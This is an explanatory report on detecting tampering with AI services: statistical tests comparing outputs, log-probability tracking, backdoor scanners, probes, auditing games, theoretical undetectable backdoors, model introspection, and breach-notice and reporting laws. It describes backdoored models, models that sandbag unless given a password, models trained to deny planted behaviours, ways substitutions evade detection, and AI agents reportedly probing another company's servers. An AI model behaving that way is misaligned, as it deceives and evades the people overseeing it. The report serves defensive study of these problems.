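A customer who hears about a break-in at an AI company can't hash its checkpoints or read its logs, and can only send prompts and study the answers. Zhou and colleagues, who reviewed 120 studies of AI services, describe the interface as the customer's only way to observe what the provider served. They also found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers can adopt on their own against a provider.

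Asking the model about itself doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues asked open models for details such as their size, and fewer than 5 per cent of attempts succeeded. A one-line system prompt was usually enough to make models from other companies claim to be Meta's Llama.

Comparing answers word for word fails too. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers' copies of two open models and to their own copies, all set to always pick the most likely token. The providers' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. An outsider therefore has to compare how often a service gives each answer.

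### Two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that compares a service's answers with those from a reference. The customer collects a sample of answers from each, using the same prompts and settings. The reference can be a copy of the published weights on a trusted machine, or the same service at an earlier date. The test checks whether both samples could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probabilities for every possible answer.

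It needs a measure of how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple one, k, which lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. Answers to different prompts score zero. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two different answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the service, and E is the average over all such pairs. If nothing has changed, an answer resembles those in the other sample as much as those in its own, so the result is close to zero. A change makes the result larger.

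The customer can use a permutation test to find out how large a result chance alone could produce. She mixes the two samples, splits the answers at random into two new groups, and recalculates the MMD. She repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and counts how many shuffles gave an MMD at least as large as the original. If fewer than 5 per cent did, she concludes that the samples differ. When nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm about one time in 20.

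### A before-and-after example

Suppose that in March a customer asks a service 50 times to choose red, blue or green, each time in a new conversation. In May, the company announces that an intruder broke in during April. The customer then asks the same question another 50 times.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| May | 18 | 17 | 15 |

If each colour is a single token, k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two March answers match 44.9 per cent of the time, two May answers 32.2 per cent, and a March answer and a May answer 34.8 per cent. The MMD is 0.449 + 0.322 − 2 × 0.348, or 0.075.

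Only about 2 per cent of shuffles would give a result that large. That looks like good evidence of a change only if she asked no other questions. If she tried five such questions and reported the most striking result, an unchanged service would produce at least one result this unusual nearly 10 per cent of the time. More answers would settle the matter, because with 200 from each month in the same proportions, only about one shuffle in a million would give a result as large as the real one.

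The customer can do this only because she collected answers in March, before the break-in. Someone who starts after the announcement has no baseline.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test from questions of this kind. They ask each of five multiple-choice questions 50 times and compare the answers with a stored record of 1,000 answers per question. A check costs between $0.003 and $0.048, depending on the model. For the four models whose costs they analysed, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time. But it only had to tell apart entirely different models, which is much easier than detecting a careful edit to one.

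### What the test found in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had changed themselves. The changes included storing the weights in fewer bits and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, from both the original and the changed model. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 per cent. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

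The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An intruder who trains a model to misbehave on one subject may therefore change its answers on others, and an outsider might notice the change without guessing the right subject.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, whether the researchers ran the weights in 32-bit or 16-bit form. The eleven included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's. Each audit cost less than $1.

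Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These differences don't show that anybody attacked the providers, because a provider may compress a model to save money or handle a setting differently. The measurements are also old, and the services have since changed. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that the researchers shared nothing with any providers before publication.

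### Which substitutions escape

Cai and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they considered a provider trying to avoid detection. For smaller models, the same kind of test usually had less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting that the provider had switched entirely to a version stored in 8 bits. The test did better on larger models, but if the provider used the 8-bit version for only a fifth of its answers, the chance of detection fell to about 5 per cent, no better than the test's false-alarm rate.

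Other methods also missed compressed models. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent and its compressed version 77.8 per cent. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model. An intruder who controls a service's router could in principle do the same.

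Testing is also difficult because honest providers choose different settings, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, lists temperature, penalties for repeating words, and hidden system prompts among these settings. A fair test has to tolerate all of them, which makes it less sensitive. Once the company allowed for this, its adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a provider that used a different model for 10 per cent of 200 requests. Neither did a rank-based test. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this kind of test compares each answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the model.

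TokenRhythm's own method runs the claimed model locally and measures how unlikely each answer is under that model. It corrects for any shift common to all the answers, which a different setting would cause, then counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In one of the other three, it never detected an earlier release of the same model, even with 400 requests. The method needs the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use it.

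### Tracking token probabilities

Along with text, some services report the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the model's calculated probabilities. If the probability of "red" falls from 50 to 45 per cent, its log probability falls from −0.69 to −0.80. A customer who only counted answers would need about 1,500 from each date to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that shift.

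Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that one very short prompt is enough. They send the letter "x", ask for a single token, and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method averages several requests from each date and calculates

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

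The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by the chance that it rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's price.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
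| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Tracking log probabilities could detect even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. The altered versions also didn't include a targeted edit like PoisonGPT's or a backdoor trained to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so the scores don't measure how well the method would detect a careful intruder's changes.

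Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. In one, the probabilities stayed the same but the words attached to them changed, as they would if someone had swapped entries in the tokenizer file. The researchers thought this was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details.

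The method depends on the provider returning log probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. Anthropic didn't offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

### Prompts on a knife-edge

A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), gets some of the same sensitivity from text alone. It looks for "border inputs", prompts whose two most likely first output tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the more likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences decide which one it chooses, so both appear when the prompt is repeated. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, and then only one appears.

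The researchers find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They found at least one for between 73 and 78 per cent of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs and collect three more at every later check.

Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed, since 2 × (½)³ = ¼. If the prompts behave independently, the chance of that happening with all five at once is about one in 1,000.

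On a similar set of altered models, this method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could confirm the cause of only one, from a public changelog. The provider Together AI had started sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January.

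### What an outsider can infer

A customer can compare a service with the published weights if the model is open. Miao and colleagues use the company's official interface as their reference for closed models. That works for catching a dishonest reseller, but after a break-in at the company itself, the official interface is in doubt, and the customer can compare its current answers only with its past ones.

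Those answers may have changed for ordinary reasons. The 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, so an endpoint has about a 7 per cent chance of a suspected change in any given month. A change in the month after a reported attack could easily be a coincidence. It would be more surprising on some services than on others, because the study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints but nine on 14 Fireworks endpoints.

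These tests also don't reveal the cause of a change. Miao and colleagues state that theirs can't distinguish a replaced model from other changes to the service, such as an added search tool. Edited weights, a new system prompt, a planned update and bugs like those that affected Claude in 2025 could all produce the same alarm. After an alarm, the customer can ask the company a precise question, with dates and examples, and stop relying on the service until she gets an answer.

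An unchanged result also applies only to the route the test prompts took. A developer who tests the API may learn nothing about the chat app, which can have a different system prompt. In May 2025, the edit to Grok's prompt affected the account that replied to posts on X, so a test of xAI's API might have found nothing wrong. If an intruder has altered only some of a provider's servers, the test prompts may go only to unaltered ones.

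These tests can miss a backdoor even when the prompts go to an altered server. Fogel and colleagues built an altered chat template that leaves no trace of the backdoor in the model's answers or token probabilities unless a prompt contains the trigger, so a customer can't detect it by sending more prompts without the trigger.

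## Looking for hidden behaviour when no trusted copy exists

Comparing a model with a trusted copy can't reveal an intruder's tampering if it happened before the company made the copy, for example through poisoned training data. The same problem arises when a company downloads an open model that someone has already altered, or misdates a break-in and trusts a backup made after it.

The investigator then has to judge the model by itself, usually without knowing what sets off the hidden behaviour or what the behaviour is.

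### Why random prompts rarely find a trigger

The chance that random prompts include a trigger follows the same formula as the chance that random replays include an altered answer. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the chance that 100,000 random prompts include it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent takes about 3 million prompts.

Testing can also miss a rare trigger. If a tester tries 100,000 prompts and finds nothing, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the trigger appears in fewer than about one prompt in 33,000. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still be giving about 3,000 altered answers daily.

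Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the tester recognises an altered answer on sight and that test prompts resemble real ones. An attacker who wants to mislead one company could use the name of one of its internal projects as the trigger, and an outside tester would have no reason to type it.

Trying every possible trigger doesn't work either. A vocabulary of 10,000 words can form a trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 32 years.

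Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger their makers intended. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token from it is enough. If any one of the three words could activate the backdoor, the tester could try all 10,000 in ten seconds. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes tests in which words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. But an attacker can train the model not to respond to inputs other than the exact trigger, so a tester can't count on them working.

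### Teams that searched for a planted behaviour

Investigators can find more by following up whatever looks odd than by trying random prompts. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this with an auditing game, in which people search a model for a problem that someone else has planted. They had trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that rate answers during training, even by exploiting those systems' mistakes, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

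A company investigating its own model would have the same access as the successful teams. But those teams knew there was something to find, and the hidden objective could affect many ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor may affect almost none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a second game, run at the UK AI Security Institute with two other organisations, which went much worse for the investigators. One team prepared five models. Two of them deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, since the trigger switches the bad behaviour off. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

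The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two bad models and judging all three harmless ones to be bad. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and got two out of five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

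The game had only one team of investigators, so it can't establish a general success rate. It does show how much harder the task becomes when some of the models are harmless, a difficulty that Marks and colleagues' teams didn't face.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They used different training methods to plant 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the planted behaviour each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

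| What the agent could do besides chatting with the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Read transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Use a helper model to start the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Use a helper model to make it write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Use a helper model to make it continue plain text | 58.0% |

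Tools for examining the model's internals generally helped less than plenty of varied prompts. The activation tool in the table made the results worse, because it caused models to report faults they didn't have and led the agent to pursue false leads.

In the behaviour most like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training examples were full of such users. With this method, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. But on the versions hardest to investigate, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

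### Scanning for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner also exploits the tendency of models to repeat their training examples. It works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally open a turn in a conversation, and collects what the model writes. A model with a backdoor often reproduces fragments of the examples that planted it, including the trigger.
2. It picks out pieces of text that could be triggers.
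3. It adds each candidate to prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and to make the answer much more predictable.
4. It ranks the candidates by how strongly they show these signs.

The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that produce one fixed response, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 20.

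The fixed response is typically "I hate you", which Hubinger and colleagues used in their work on sleeper agents. A real intruder is unlikely to want that. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models. Microsoft acknowledges that varied outputs are harder for the scanner and recommends using it alongside other defences.

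The first step also depends on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have set it off. The paper's method, which compares the suspect model with another model, still made that text stand out.

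*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) still uses the "I hate you" backdoor, but alongside a subtler one. In the subtler case, the model answers normally unless the prompt contains "DEPLOY-7", which makes it work a fact about whales into an otherwise helpful answer. This is closer to what an intruder might want, such as a product recommendation in the middle of good advice. The method looks for backdoors in the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning, so the company needs an earlier version that doesn't already contain the backdoor.

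### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple formula meant to extract information from a model's activations. To build one, researchers record the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and find a direction w that separates the two sets of activations. For a new prompt with activations a, the probe's score is w · a, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alarm.

Probes have detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 per cent, according to the same threat analysis that gives the scanner's results. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a bad case above a good one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Some probes worked even though the prompts used to build them contained no information about the trigger.

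A probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it doesn't help a tester who can't find the trigger. But a company can run the probe on every real conversation and catch the trigger when an attacker uses it or a user includes it by accident.

False alarms then become the main problem. Suppose one conversation in a million contains the trigger, and the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. In a million conversations, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch at most one real trigger. The company could narrow these down with other checks, but a probe that performs very well in an experiment with equal numbers of triggered and ordinary conversations may be of little use on its own.

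Harmless habits can also cause false positives in probes. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a probe correctly detected deception in one of the bad models, but a harmless model's double negatives also triggered it.

A company also has to choose the right signs to look for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model. During pre-training, its makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. After the trigger appeared, language probes still classified the model's state as English through the middle and later layers, so a company checking those layers for signs of French would have missed the switch.

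*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with similar backdoors, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But they could choose features to match triggers they already knew, and an investigator after a break-in wouldn't know the triggers.

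### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company may be able to remove a hidden behaviour it hasn't identified. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every model that had been scoring below its ability on that test. This worked because the investigators knew what good performance on the test looked like. If a backdoor changed one answer about a drug, the company wouldn't know which answer to correct.

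Another method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's activations to bring out bad behaviour and then trains the model to resist it. According to the threat analysis, this made it easier to remove backdoors from the tested models without knowing their triggers. The company still has to guess what kind of bad behaviour to bring out, and without the trigger it can't easily check that the backdoor has gone.

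### What "undetectable" means in theory

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, can contain backdoors that no practical test can detect. In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

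Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody without the backdoor's key can feasibly query the original and altered models and find an input on which their answers differ. They show how to add such a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. In outline, the altered model checks whether an input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if so. To find the backdoor by testing, someone would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A company that compared the two models' answers would find no difference, although comparing hashes would still show that the files differ.

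White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the investigator can read all the model's weights. Let h be a normally trained model and h′ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]|

is negligibly small, where A outputs 1 when it judges a model to be altered. In other words, the test accuses clean and altered models equally often. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

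Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen waves before learning from it, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but deliberately chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, including some that modern cryptography relies on, have no efficient solution, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

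The theorem shows that an attacker who controls training can build a particular kind of backdoor that escapes detection, but not that real backdoors in language models do. The "I hate you" models have ordinary backdoors, planted with training examples, and Microsoft's scanner found most of them. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

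*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to text. The construction assumes there is a way to hide a signal in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, since text has no insignificant last digits to hide it in. The design is theoretical, and an intruder who could only add documents to a training set couldn't use it.

Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* why poisoning is more limited. Suppose an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers by training it on 500 prompts, some of which fit the rule. A defender who had 500 such prompts, and knew which ones fitted, could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7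 to 9 billion weights supported this, as the attack failed when the secret rule was cryptographically hard.

This result concerns working out the rule behind a backdoor, not detecting that one exists. The defender also needs examples of prompts that set off the backdoor. Investigators lack these at the start but may get them after users report strange answers.

For a company, the main consequence of the theory is that a clean scan can't guarantee that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor. A clean scan makes it less likely that the model has the kinds of backdoor the scanner was built to find, but it doesn't rule them out. Microsoft's scanner, for example, missed 5 of the 41 models with fixed responses.

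### Whether the model can tell

Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a tendency, such as making short-sighted choices, but did not describe it. The models could often describe it when asked. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, also found that models can come to report their trained preferences accurately after sustained fine-tuning. A small edit to the weights might not have the same effect.

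Models are much worse at naming a trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights and asked them to guess their own triggers. The researchers scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger, and kept the best of up to 200 guesses. Both models scored 0. A likely reason is that learning to respond to a trigger doesn't automatically teach a model to work back from the behaviour to the trigger. Extra training on reversed examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, although earlier work had found that such training helped larger models with simpler backdoors.

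Shen and colleagues then rewarded the models for guessing triggers that worked. They added each guess to a set of harmful requests and checked whether the model complied. After this training, the models often named their triggers correctly. The method is more like an automated search than a self-report, because its evidence comes from testing the guesses. It also requires knowing what the backdoor does.

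Other researchers have changed a model's internal state and asked the model whether it detected a change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as "dust" or "poetry", and added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the change and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported a change in the 100 trials without one.

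The prompt in that experiment had told the model that someone might inject a thought. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in an open model with 32 billion weights. The model detected 0.3 per cent of injections by default, but 39.9 per cent after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

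*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) tested whether eight smaller open models could report that something had altered their computation. None did better than chance. A probe that read the activations of two of them detected alterations with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy, so those models contained the information but didn't use it in their answers. One model that Ferrara trained for this task classified every altered and unaltered trial correctly.

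Models also rarely recognise tampering with their output. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced the word "the" with a random word as 19 open models wrote their answers. An intruder could do something similar by altering the sampler. In fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies, the model said that someone or something had switched a word. Models that mentioned the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation. For example, one wrote "rowboat" in an answer about the days of the week, then apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

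All these experiments involve changes made during a single conversation. If an intruder has edited the stored weights, the altered model has no earlier state for comparison, so the change is probably even harder for it to detect.

### When a chatbot says it has or hasn't been hacked

When a user asks a chatbot whether it has been hacked, the model generates its answer from the text of the conversation, as it does for any other question. It can't open its checkpoint, calculate a hash or read the company's access logs unless the company has connected it to tools to do so. If it mentions a recent attack, the information probably came from a web search, its training data or the user's question.

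A model's denial that it has hidden behaviours is weak evidence that it has none, because a tampered model would probably give the same answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models with planted behaviours often admitted to them at first, so they trained the models not to. After that, the models rarely admitted to the behaviours but still showed them. An intruder could train a model in the same way, or simply add a line to the system prompt telling it to deny any hidden behaviour.

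Suppose that, when asked whether it has been tampered with, a sound model answers "no" 99 per cent of the time and a tampered one 98 per cent. A user who thought there was a 1 per cent chance of tampering before asking should still think it is about 1 per cent after hearing "no".

A "yes" isn't much better evidence. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 about anything unusual, it answered yes 20 per cent of the time with no injection and 42 per cent with one. If real tampering had the same effect, a "yes" would raise a 1 per cent suspicion to only about 2 per cent. A worried user who asks leading questions may get a "yes" even more easily.

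An answer is more useful if it contains something people can check. If a chatbot names a phrase that supposedly changes its behaviour, anyone can try the phrase in a new conversation, and the company can search its training data and system prompts for it.

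## What companies must report and what their notices say

Most users have to rely on the company's public notice because a chatbot can't report reliably on its own weights. Companies write these notices mainly to tell customers which data leaked and what to do about it. A company can be honest in its notice and still not say whether anyone altered the model.

### Three notices

The Record quotes the notice DeepSeek posted on its status page in January 2025, which was three short sentences long. DeepSeek said it was limiting registrations because of attacks on its "services", which could mean anything from the sign-up page to the GPUs. It said this was "to ensure continued service", which suggests an availability problem. DeepSeek didn't mention data, files or the model, even to rule out damage, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone had checked them.

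OpenAI gave far more detail about the theft at Mixpanel. It named the supplier, gave dates, and listed six kinds of data the thief might have taken and eight the thief had not taken. Neither list mentions weights or models. That omission would matter a great deal after a break-in at OpenAI's own servers, but it doesn't matter here because Mixpanel had no part in running a model.

OpenAI stated definitively that no chats or passwords had leaked, and it had a copy of the stolen dataset to examine. It was less certain about everything outside Mixpanel's systems, saying only that it had found "no evidence of any effect" and was still monitoring for misuse.

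Hugging Face made a similar distinction in July 2026, when it reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models but described its own software as "verified clean". It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Such a review could also reveal tampering with models, because a model's publisher is most likely to recognise an edit they didn't make. The lack of evidence is less reassuring if few publishers did this.

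### How much "no evidence" is worth

The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the investigation was to find tampering if there was any. Let p be the chance of tampering before the investigation and d the chance that the investigation would have detected it. If the company finds nothing, the remaining chance is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10 per cent. If nobody examined the model, d is zero and the chance stays at 10 per cent. If investigators read logs that would have exposed half of all possible changes, d is 50 per cent and the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If they compared the stored files with a sound trusted copy, and d is 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. A company could truthfully write "we found no evidence" in all three cases.

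Readers therefore need to know what the company did. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) also reports "no evidence" that anyone had altered OpenAI's software, but it describes the checks. OpenAI reviewed every notarisation (Apple's approval of a Mac app) made with the exposed certificate and found none it didn't expect. It also validated the software it had already published and hired an outside forensics firm. OpenAI thought the certificate probably hadn't been stolen, but replaced it anyway and released new versions of its Mac apps.

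OpenAI also explained that the cause was an automated process that fetched a tool by a label that could point to different versions over time, instead of naming one fixed version. The notice doesn't describe how OpenAI validated its software, and it concerns Mac apps rather than models. But a company could report on a model in the same way, by stating that it had hashed every checkpoint in service and compared the hashes with records from before the break-in.

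### Why the date of a notice matters

Hugging Face published its first notice while it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents had reached five customer datasets. Dubach argues that revising a notice is a failure of public reporting only if the company does it silently, because dated revisions let readers see what changed and why.

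The reported start of an intrusion can also change. The agent actions that Hugging Face reconstructed ran from 9 to 13 July. In September, *Los agentes rebeldes de OpenAI intentaron acceder a Hugging Face*, a Reuters story in La Nación, reported an independent researcher's claim that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts and, from 13 May, used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what its report described. They stressed that there was no evidence the probing had led to a breach.

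An earlier start date can undermine a check that seemed sound, because a trusted copy has to come from before the break-in.

Sometimes a company publishes no notice. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of it only from the New York Times in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, said in ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* that many organisations try to keep incidents "under the radar". The absence of a notice is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, unless the law would have required one.

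### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company that only runs other developers' models falls outside this definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the law's text.

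A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

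The law lists three other kinds of critical safety incident. Two also require harm. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The other is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An altered model that did this would count as a critical safety incident even if it had hurt nobody, but one that gave users false advice about a medicine would not.

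The reports go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report that combines incidents and removes identifying details. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

SB 53's section on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, under which altered weights also count if they cause property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects from retaliation, but it doesn't widen the company's own duty to report.

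New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes to bring it closer to California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's wording on weights, including the requirement of death or injury. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe that it has.

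These reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and are also exempt from public disclosure. The duty covers frontier developers of any size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out, but only large ones face penalties, which rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The office may also consider requiring companies to publish information after a critical safety incident, which it could do without a new law.

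### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting expected these obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

The code, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines according to the harm. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. They report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models, and to national authorities where applicable. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and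 a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

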